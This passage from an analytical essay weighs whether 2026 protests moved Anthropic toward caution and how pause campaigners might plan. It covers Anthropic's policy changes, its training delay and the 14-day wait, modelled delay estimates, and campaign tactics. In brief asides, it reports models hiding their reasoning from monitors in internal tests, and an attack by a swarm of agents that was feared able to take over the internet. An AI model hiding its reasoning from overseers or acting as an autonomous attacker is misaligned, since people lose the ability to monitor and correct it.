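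| 2026 | Step | Costly to Anthropic? | Matched a rejectionist demand? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic loosens its Responsible Scaling Policy | No, it removed a possible cost | No, the reverse | Competition |
| 4 June | *When AI builds itself* | Barely | Closely: pause if others do | Faster capabilities |
| 28 July | Staff letter on pacing | Barely | Partly: prepare to slow down | Worry among staff |
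| 12 September | Amodei's first essay on pacing | Somewhat | No | Faster capabilities and the Hugging Face incident |
| 30 November | Training delay, release pause and 14-day wait | Yes | Partly | Faster capabilities and worry among staff |

### Dropping the promise to stop alone

The promise in the 2023 policy covered both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. Rejectionists could at least partly welcome that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits it. The company now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, according to a TIME article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

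Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the change to threats from the Pentagon, which gave the company an ultimatum that same week. The timing fits, but other evidence counts against this explanation, and Kaplan's own fits better. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for more purposes and had no obvious interest in a promise about training. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demands. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April after the company had lost the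 contract, still has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Five months earlier, Guido Reichstadter had spent 30 days on hunger strike outside the company, asking it to stop. If the strike had any effect on the policy, it was too weak to preserve the only promise close to what he had asked for.

### A pause if everyone else pauses

In March, protesters set off from Anthropic's headquarters to ask the leading companies for a more modest commitment, to pause if the others paused too.

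In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's systems. They warned that AI might eventually design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and they thought the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had stopped.

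This step came closer to a protest demand than any other in 2026, but the resemblance is weak evidence that protest influenced it. The idea predated March, since the 2023 open letter had already asked for a verifiable pause by all the main developers. Favaro and Clark also spend most of their text on a reason of their own, the company's data on how quickly AI was speeding up its work.

Anthropic gave up little by taking this step, because the pledge depends on a verification system that nobody has built. Favaro and Clark promised research to help build one. They explained that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly kept going could take the lead. They also repeated Kaplan's point from February that one company could pause immediately but would achieve much less alone.

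Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause" just as it prepared to go public. ControlAI objected that Anthropic was not urging a pause, since wanting the world to have the option to pause doesn't commit anyone to using it. It argued that Anthropic was being deliberately vague to please both sides, and pointed to a CNN interview after the text came out. Asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, Clark began by saying that the company had built amazingly powerful technology and "We're going to keep building it". ControlAI told campaigners not to count vague statements as wins.

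ControlAI never mentions the sentence about what Anthropic would do if others verifiably stopped, which sets a condition that people could one day check. ControlAI could answer that "we expect" falls short of "we will", and ControlAI is plainly right that the text did not call for a pause. But campaigners can do more with a conditional pledge than ControlAI acknowledges. They can ask the other companies to make the same pledge, and ask Anthropic how much it is spending on verification.

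### The staff letter and the September essay

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that Amodei was among the signers. Critics called the letter naive about China and a bid for regulatory capture. They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

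Signing the letter required no sacrifice from Anthropic. The letter shows that concern about speed was widespread among the people building the models, but it isn't evidence that employees pushed a reluctant management into anything, because the chief executive signed it too.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators' access was the only one of his three steps that Anthropic took alone. The other two were common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with governments such as China's.

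Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down were AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He did not mention protesters, though a chief executive who was giving in to them might not want to admit it. The essay's content is better evidence of whether they influenced him. He ruled out the halt that rejectionists had demanded, and outside evaluation is something moderate campaigners ask for.

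Anthropic let METR review its internal data from mid-August, and METR published its findings on 5 November, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts this finding with Amodei's essay. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR's data ended in late October, too soon to show much effect from a promise made in September. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

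### What Anthropic gave up in November

The measures that Amodei announced on 30 November were the first to slow the company's own work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

- Pretraining of the next generation of models moves from November to January, or later if the company is not satisfied with its safety work by then.
- General release of new frontier models stops until the filters that catch misuse improve. Some launches have already slipped.
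- More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, move to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had moved in earlier months.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving future models.

Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to require. Anthropic has also continued its smaller research projects, which he expects to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

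Even so, the package looks costly. A company that holds back finished products loses sales, and Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which added roughly $190 billion to the company's value. This doesn't show that the delay did no harm or that caution raises a company's value, because good news about revenue could easily have hidden a loss from the delay. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), linked the rise to rumours of unexpectedly high revenue in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the market as a whole was also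 up and that Anthropic's shares had already climbed the previous Friday.

The measures also overlap with what rejectionists want. Some of the people outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day of its stock-market debut, had called for a ban on using AI to design its own successors, and a two-week wait is a very small step in that direction. That protest came too late to explain much, because the company had been moving staff for months and by 24 November a spokesperson was already telling Axios about a delay to pretraining. Protesters could still have influenced the company over the longer period since September 2025.

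### Why the company might have slowed down anyway

**Security incidents.** Amodei says that no incident or credible threat of one caused the delay. But he had earlier cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down in general, and said that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. Incidents probably helped change his mind in September without setting the date in November.

Faster capabilities are the explanation that best fits the content of the measures. Weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The 14-day wait deals with that problem, and better security makes sense for a company whose next model will be more dangerous if stolen.

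*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people of the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones entirely. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had shown managers that employees with such concerns might leave and voice them publicly.

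Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published the essay less than two weeks after the company's share listing. A cynic could say that the company held back bad news until it had raised its $81 billion. But if the essay had come out before the listing, the same cynic could have called it an advertisement to cautious investors. Because a cynical explanation would fit either date, the actual date doesn't support it. The listing prospectus would be better evidence, since anyone can check what the company told investors there about the training schedule.

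OpenAI provides a rough comparison. It told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Sam Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. Both companies had protesters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of protest. But when two rivals move in the same direction at about the same time, they are probably reacting to something they share, which is more likely to be the technology than Reichstadter's protest.

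Rejectionists may still have influenced the company through its staff. Reichstadter addressed his appeal to Anthropic's employees as well as its managers, and an engineer who walks past a hunger striker every morning might find it easier to speak up in a meeting. But the worries Mills reports are about what the models did in internal tests, such as hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Employees would have seen those results with or without a protest. Interviews could help if researchers asked employees what had changed their minds before mentioning protesters.

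### A better candidate for constraint

The evidence of influence is clearer for criticism of Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill than for any of the protests. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a stronger position than the draft on all three disputed points. He wanted government agencies, or organisations that they license, to test frontier models, rather than unlicensed evaluators. He accepted that the government should be able to block training as well as releases through an administrative process, rather than having to go to court. And he wrote that federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

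The critics made specific objections before the company publicly conceded the one about state laws. Process tracing can show little more than that without internal documents. However, Amodei had already asked in June for government powers to block unsafe models, so he was partly returning to his earlier position. An essay also commits the company to less than a bill does, so the next draft of the bill will be better evidence. If the opposition did constrain the company, most of the credit belongs to moderate campaigners, who had a rival bill to compare with Anthropic's.

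### How much time the delay buys

In its response to the November essay, the AI Futures Project estimated how long the measures would delay dangerous capabilities. The group's computer model projects when AI will reach certain milestones and how much a given policy would delay them. The results are medians of very wide distributions.

According to Lifland, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate depends on the assumption that research continues while the training run waits. Anthropic's researchers can spend those weeks improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than one started in November.

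The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay grows because each new AI model starts helping with the next one later than it otherwise would. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation, the delays rise to about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Those estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

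Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two to three days can both be right, because the first is about the effect on Anthropic and the second is about when dangerous AI arrives. A competitor could overtake Anthropic during a six-week gap even if dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time. Constraint depends on how much the company loses, so the delay could count as constraint and still do little for anyone's safety. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the value of what Anthropic does with the time. If better security prevents the theft of a model, the six weeks could be worth far more than a three-day delay in dangerous AI.

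In June, ControlAI predicted that Amodei might argue less openly against people who want a pause, and that the companies would change little about what they did. But Amodei openly rejected a pause again in November. ControlAI could cite Lifland's estimate to support the second part of its prediction, while Anthropic could dispute that part by pointing to the models it withheld and the staff it reassigned.

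### What "pacing" did to the middle

Anthropic's middle position in 2023 was responsible scaling. Within seven months of dropping that policy's central promise, it had a new middle position called pacing, which it could defend without saying when it would stop. On this view, the company replaced one moderate label with another. Amodei's statements about a pause support the suspicion. In June, his company expected to pause if others verifiably did. In November, he rejected a pause, and two of his reasons, AI's benefits and his confidence that companies can build it safely, would still apply if China stopped too.

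But his new position is also closer to the rejectionists' than his January position was. He now wants a legal limit on how fast AI can improve AI. The White House has joined in to some extent, recommending steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators in its Accord on Super Intelligence. A campaigner proposing all this in 2023 would have sounded fairly radical.

The company also doesn't control what "pacing" means. Amodei defines it as building AI at "a balanced rate" and says it does not mean halting. The AI Futures Project defines it as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. That definition allows a long pause, which the group wants, and anyone can use it to ask how many days a measure delays such AI.

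So Anthropic may have moved towards its opponents while still holding the middle position. How much the rejectionists gain from the move depends on whether any of it becomes law. The company can end a 14-day experiment whenever it likes, just as it ended the promise it made in 2023, but it could not end a waiting period that Congress imposed on every developer.

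## Choosing how to oppose when the company may gain

Rejectionists want limits that Anthropic cannot drop when they become inconvenient. A campaign that makes such limits more likely may be worth running even if it also makes the company look reasonable. Campaigners and funders therefore need to compare the two effects and know which changes to a campaign would improve the balance.

### When a campaign breaks even

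Suppose a campaign raises the chance of binding limits on AI development by *g* percentage points. It also improves the company's reputation by *r* points on a 100-point scale. The company uses its reputation to argue for weaker rules, so each point it gains lowers the chance of binding limits by *s* percentage points. The campaign's overall effect on that chance is

*g* − *r* × *s*

With the invented values *g* = 3, *r* = 4 and *s* = 0.5, the company's gain cancels 2 of the 3 points, so the campaign still adds 1. It would add nothing if *r* rose to *g*/*s* = 6.

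Nobody has measured these quantities for a real AI campaign. A gain of 4 points is about what the moderate climate group received in the experiment by Simpson and colleagues, but that group was not a company. The value of *s* is close to a guess. The formula is mainly useful for finding out where people disagree. If the other two values stay the same, this campaign backfires when *g* is below 2, *r* is above 6 or *s* is above 0.75, so someone who thinks it backfires can say which of these they believe.

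The table shows how the target and tactics might change the result. All the numbers are invented, and *s* is 0.5 throughout.

| Campaign | *g* | *r* | Loss (*r* × *s*) | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockades at rivals' offices only | 3 | 8 | 4 | −1 |
| Blockades at every developer's offices | 3 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| Lawful marches past every developer's offices | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| The same marches, while an independent group promotes a bill | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +2.5 |

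In this example, the company gains twice as much if the protesters spare it, because people may take their silence about it as approval. Marches attract less attention than blockades but create less contrast. The order of the options could easily change. For example, blockades at every office would do better than marches alone if they added 4 points instead of 3. If the protesters' accusations damaged the company's reputation, *r* would be negative and the second effect would help the campaign.

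### Carrying on regardless

A campaigner who thinks *g* is large can carry on and accept that the company benefits. This is honest, since people who believe that frontier AI should stop can keep saying so.

In a 2026 appeal to funders, PauseAI argued that a social movement could make efforts to govern AI significantly more likely to succeed, and that donors badly neglect this work. One of its British protesters says that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important. The protester admits that this may not be the politicians' real objection, but thinks it is still worth removing. The protester also believes that many people close to power worry about AI but can't say so without losing standing, and that news about protests makes the subject easier to raise.

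These are reasons to expect a positive *g*, but they come from people who were asking for money or defending their own work. The gain may also be hard to undo once the company has hired more researchers and raised more money.

Funders also need to check which organisation they are funding. PauseAI has officially withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US and told funders that the American group has different leaders and a different approach.

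### Naming the cautious developer too

Campaigners can criticise Anthropic as often as its rivals. This denies it the advantage of lighter treatment and keeps people from assuming that the protesters approve of it. But a protest outside Anthropic's offices puts the company and its most radical critics in the same news story, which invites people to compare them.

If protesters condemn Anthropic equally whether it delays a model or releases it early, they also remove one reason for it to delay. Mowshowitz judges the company case by case, because he thinks it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Campaigners could do this publicly by holding every developer to the same list of standards and reporting which ones each developer meets.

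PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind was a step in this direction. A volunteer says that it focused on particular testing commitments the company had broken, and that the organisers considered how the company's staff would feel. When a complaint is that specific, the company knows what it could do to end the protest.

### Giving up disruption

In the experiments on other movements, disruptive tactics produced most of the contrast and lowered support for the radicals, so avoiding those tactics should reduce *r*. It may also reduce *g*, because lawful AI protests have been easy to ignore. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

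Opponents could get attention through large turnout instead of disruption. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but rich technologists' conversations about extinction will not. A large turnout would also make it harder to dismiss the protesters as a strange minority, but their message might then have little to do with catastrophic risk.

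A group that gives up blockades can still run into the same trouble because of what its spokespeople say. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning the companies' laboratories to the ground. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

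### Demands that a vague statement cannot meet

The March protesters demanded, in Transformer's paraphrase, that "CEOs should commit to pause AI development if everyone else does too". Amodei has now come close to saying this. He rejected a pause in his November essay, but a week later Betz (2026) reported, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support one if it included a verifiable global freeze that covered China. Amodei also warned against delays by the United States alone. The protesters could count this as a victory, but it requires nothing of Anthropic until governments agree on a freeze and a way to check it.

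The July staff letter has a similar weakness. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Someone could sign it whether they expected a slowdown to be necessary next month or never.

A better demand specifies who must do what, by when, and who will check. For example, campaigners could ask Anthropic to extend its 14-day waiting period for new models to 60 days, the minimum that Amodei wants Congress to require, and to let its outside evaluators confirm publicly that it did so. Anthropic might reasonably answer that it cannot wait that long unless its rivals do too. But it would have to agree or refuse, because publishing an essay would not meet the demand.

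Precise demands can go out of date. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today. He thinks popular movements struggle to change their demands because supporters see the change as betrayal. PauseAI has had this problem. Critics noticed that the group said on its website that it wanted to require government approval for training any model above roughly a billion parameters, which is now very small. It also wanted to prohibit models likely to score above 86 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unless developers could guarantee their safety. Many harmless models already scored higher. A defender replied that the page was probably outdated and that the group wanted to restrict only stronger AI.

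Campaigners can avoid much of this by being precise about dates, actions and checks, and by defining the models in relative terms, such as "any model more capable than the company's best current one". Lifland suggests another kind of limit, a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. He prefers this to Amodei's proposal to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, which would require officials to make difficult judgements about each model.

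### Paying for an independent middle

Funders can also support moderate campaigners, so that Anthropic is not the only moderate the public hears from. Some potential partners already hold office, including the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI. In September 2026, these sponsors published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, which calls recent incidents of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot". These legislators can ask for stronger rules and, unlike Anthropic, do not sell AI models.

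Leicht recommends narrow organisations such as Encode, which presented itself as a youth group and supported laws against child sexual abuse material. Opponents find it harder to link such a group to PauseAI because it doesn't present itself mainly as an AI safety organisation.

He also warns funders against supporting popular movements at all. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when people see the two as clearly distinct, and a shared donor makes them easy to connect. His example is the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill in 2025. He thinks they did so partly because the opposition looked like a genuine popular revolt. If donors had organised it, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as bought.

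This is a serious objection to funding both confrontational and cooperative activists. In the bargaining game described earlier, the cooperative activists gained by paying the confrontational ones, but the companies in that game could not discredit the cooperative group by exposing the payment. A donor who already pays for protests may do better to let someone else fund the cooperative groups.

### Shlegeris on working as a moderate

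Funders also have to decide how close a moderate should be to the companies. Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems that might misbehave. He tries to persuade companies to adopt relatively cheap safety measures, and argues that this work makes people think more clearly than campaigning for radical change does. Employees of AI companies know the subject well and notice weak arguments, whereas politicians and the public usually know less and give the issue little time. In his experience, people who campaign for radical policies feel less pressure to get the details right.

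He is enthusiastic about many radical projects and does not conclude that moderates have the better strategy. He thinks working inside a company also poses substantial risks to clear thinking. When someone asked what his approach had achieved, he said that companies were researching ways to control untrustworthy AI and to some extent planned to use them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that moderates are selected for believing "nice-sounding moderate things", and cited a forecast from Open Philanthropy that placed human-level AI around 2050. Others answered that a couple of poor forecasts are weak evidence about moderates in general. A more practical reply was that the better you know people, the harder it is to see them as doing harm. Shlegeris accepted a related point, that someone who needs a company's cooperation cannot criticise it as freely, but said he could still be blunt in private. One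 reader thought that made things worse, because nobody outside the conversation could correct him.

A PauseAI volunteer saw the two approaches as a "pincer movement", in which radicals prepare an audience for moderate persuasion. The volunteer campaigned out of conviction, but found it reassuring that the work might do some good even if the demand for a pause was wrong. In the same discussion, the volunteer admitted to having trouble getting into real conversations with people at frontier developers. The two kinds of campaigner may therefore need each other, since Shlegeris has access to those people and PauseAI can apply public pressure.

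If combined pressure from radicals and moderates works, managers who are worried about protests are likely to agree to more of what Shlegeris asks. Nobody seems to have tested this. The pressure could also help Anthropic, which can cite its cooperation with outside researchers as evidence of its good sense. Funders who want moderate groups to stay independent should therefore support some that do not rely on a company for access, data or money.

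### Whether pause advocates harm their own cause

Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that people who worry about catastrophe should oppose calls for a pause. He wrote it in spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction.

He argues that support for a pause comes mainly from the populist wings of both parties, and that centrist senators can block whatever such a coalition proposes. The coalition could still win after an upheaval, but its members worried about jobs or the environment would outnumber those worried about extinction. They would want a result before the next presidential primaries and would probably accept a ban that applied only to the United States. Money, chips and researchers would then move abroad, and development would restart in countries where American voters have no influence.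 He thinks this would be worse than no pause.

Leicht also denies that the demand for a pause is a useful radical flank, because there are no friendly moderates to benefit from it. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman did not offer a gentler version of the bill, and their responses included the word "idiocy". Leicht expects legislators to condemn the pause as an easy way to show they are not against technology. Anthropic can do the same, so this partly supports the argument about contrast, though politicians benefit too.

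One advocate of a pause replied that Leicht assumes politics will not change, even though concern about AI is growing unusually fast. The advocate expected national-security officials to resist a US-only pause, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one. The advocate also argued that a movement against AI was forming anyway, so people worried about extinction should join it and try to steer it. Another reader noted that the Sanders bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws, which partly addresses the worry that development would move abroad.

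Leicht responded that this relies on officials who are strong enough to delay a popular pause for months or years but do not stop it. He agreed that the movement would form whatever anyone did, but he thought people worried about extinction would have too little influence to secure the difficult international part and would damage their credibility by joining.

Leicht's claim about missing moderates looks weaker than it did in the spring. By October, Congress had a bill that safety advocates preferred to Anthropic's, and the sponsors of the state laws were campaigning openly. His own plan looks modest beside a ban on data centres. He wants transparency rules and whistleblower protections first, then independent audits of AI developers, and finally narrow laws to fix whatever problems the auditors find. He concedes that "No good policy happens without adjacent bad ideas to moderate between".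 His critic's best objection is that the plan does not say what to do if the auditors conclude that only a global pause would be safe enough.

Leicht's warning about a pause in one country is harder to dismiss. Campaigners can reduce the risk by saying in advance which versions of a pause they would oppose. A group that wants an international agreement could refuse to support a domestic ban unless the bill also required the government to seek such an agreement.

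### How hard alignment is

Whether Anthropic's gain is bad news depends largely on how hard it is to make powerful AI behave as people intend. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it would probably require international coordination.

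If Amodei is right, a law that requires testing and better security may be enough. He has asked for such a law, so the company's reputation could help to pass it, which would make *s* negative. With *s* = −0.25 and the earlier values of *g* = 3 and *r* = 4, the campaign adds 4 points instead of 1.

Now suppose Lifland is right and only a long international slowdown would be enough. The company's chief executive argues against stopping and supports a pause only on a condition that may never be met, so each point of reputation could do more damage. With *s* = 1, the same campaign reduces the chance of sufficient limits by 1 point, even before accounting for how much harder a treaty is to win than a testing law.

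Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy might go further and support Anthropic directly, to strengthen the race to the top. Discussing StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter defended the company by pointing out that the delay was only one of several costly steps.

Amodei acknowledges that a company has the most influence over its rivals when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. He adds that the race to the top still works when a company is behind, though less strongly. Mowshowitz considers this a reason not to lead, because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. A sympathetic employee or donor could take a position between the two by supporting the company's safety research and the stronger parts of its legislative proposals without helping it build more capable models.

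Many people are unsure how hard alignment is, and so whether the world needs careful development or a long slowdown. Supporting independent moderates and making precise demands are useful in either case, because both require somebody to check the companies. Backing Anthropic or blockading it is riskier for people who are unsure, because each depends more on one view being right.

### Signs that the company is gaining

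Campaigners can watch for changes after a protest and adjust their plans.

| Where to look | The company may be gaining | The company is probably not gaining |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and hearings | Legislators cite calls for a halt when they explain why they prefer the company's bill | They prefer an independent group's bill, or call the company extreme |
| News reports | Journalists present the company as the sensible answer to the protesters | They ask independent experts, or examine the protesters' complaint |
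| Opinion polls | The company's rating rises compared with its rivals' | Its rating falls, or its rivals' ratings rise just as much |
| Recruitment | Candidates who know of the protests accept more of its offers | More candidates refuse and mention the protesters' arguments |
| Donations | Moderate campaigners lose donors who now trust the company | Moderate campaigners raise more |
| The company's response | It quotes the protesters' most extreme claims and changes nothing | It makes a costly change that they asked for |

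No single sign is conclusive. Fortune reported David Sacks's complaint that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI" (after the American offices that license drivers). This suggests that contrast with radical opponents has done little to improve the company's standing with Sacks, but it isn't evidence of how other officials see the company. Recruits' statements are also unreliable. Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's values to improve their chances of getting the job, so the share of offers that candidates accept is better evidence than the reasons they give.

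Campaigners should decide before a protest which results would make them change course, because afterwards they may be tempted to explain away bad results. A group might agree to stop its blockades if the company's rating rises relative to its rivals' after two blockades in a row.
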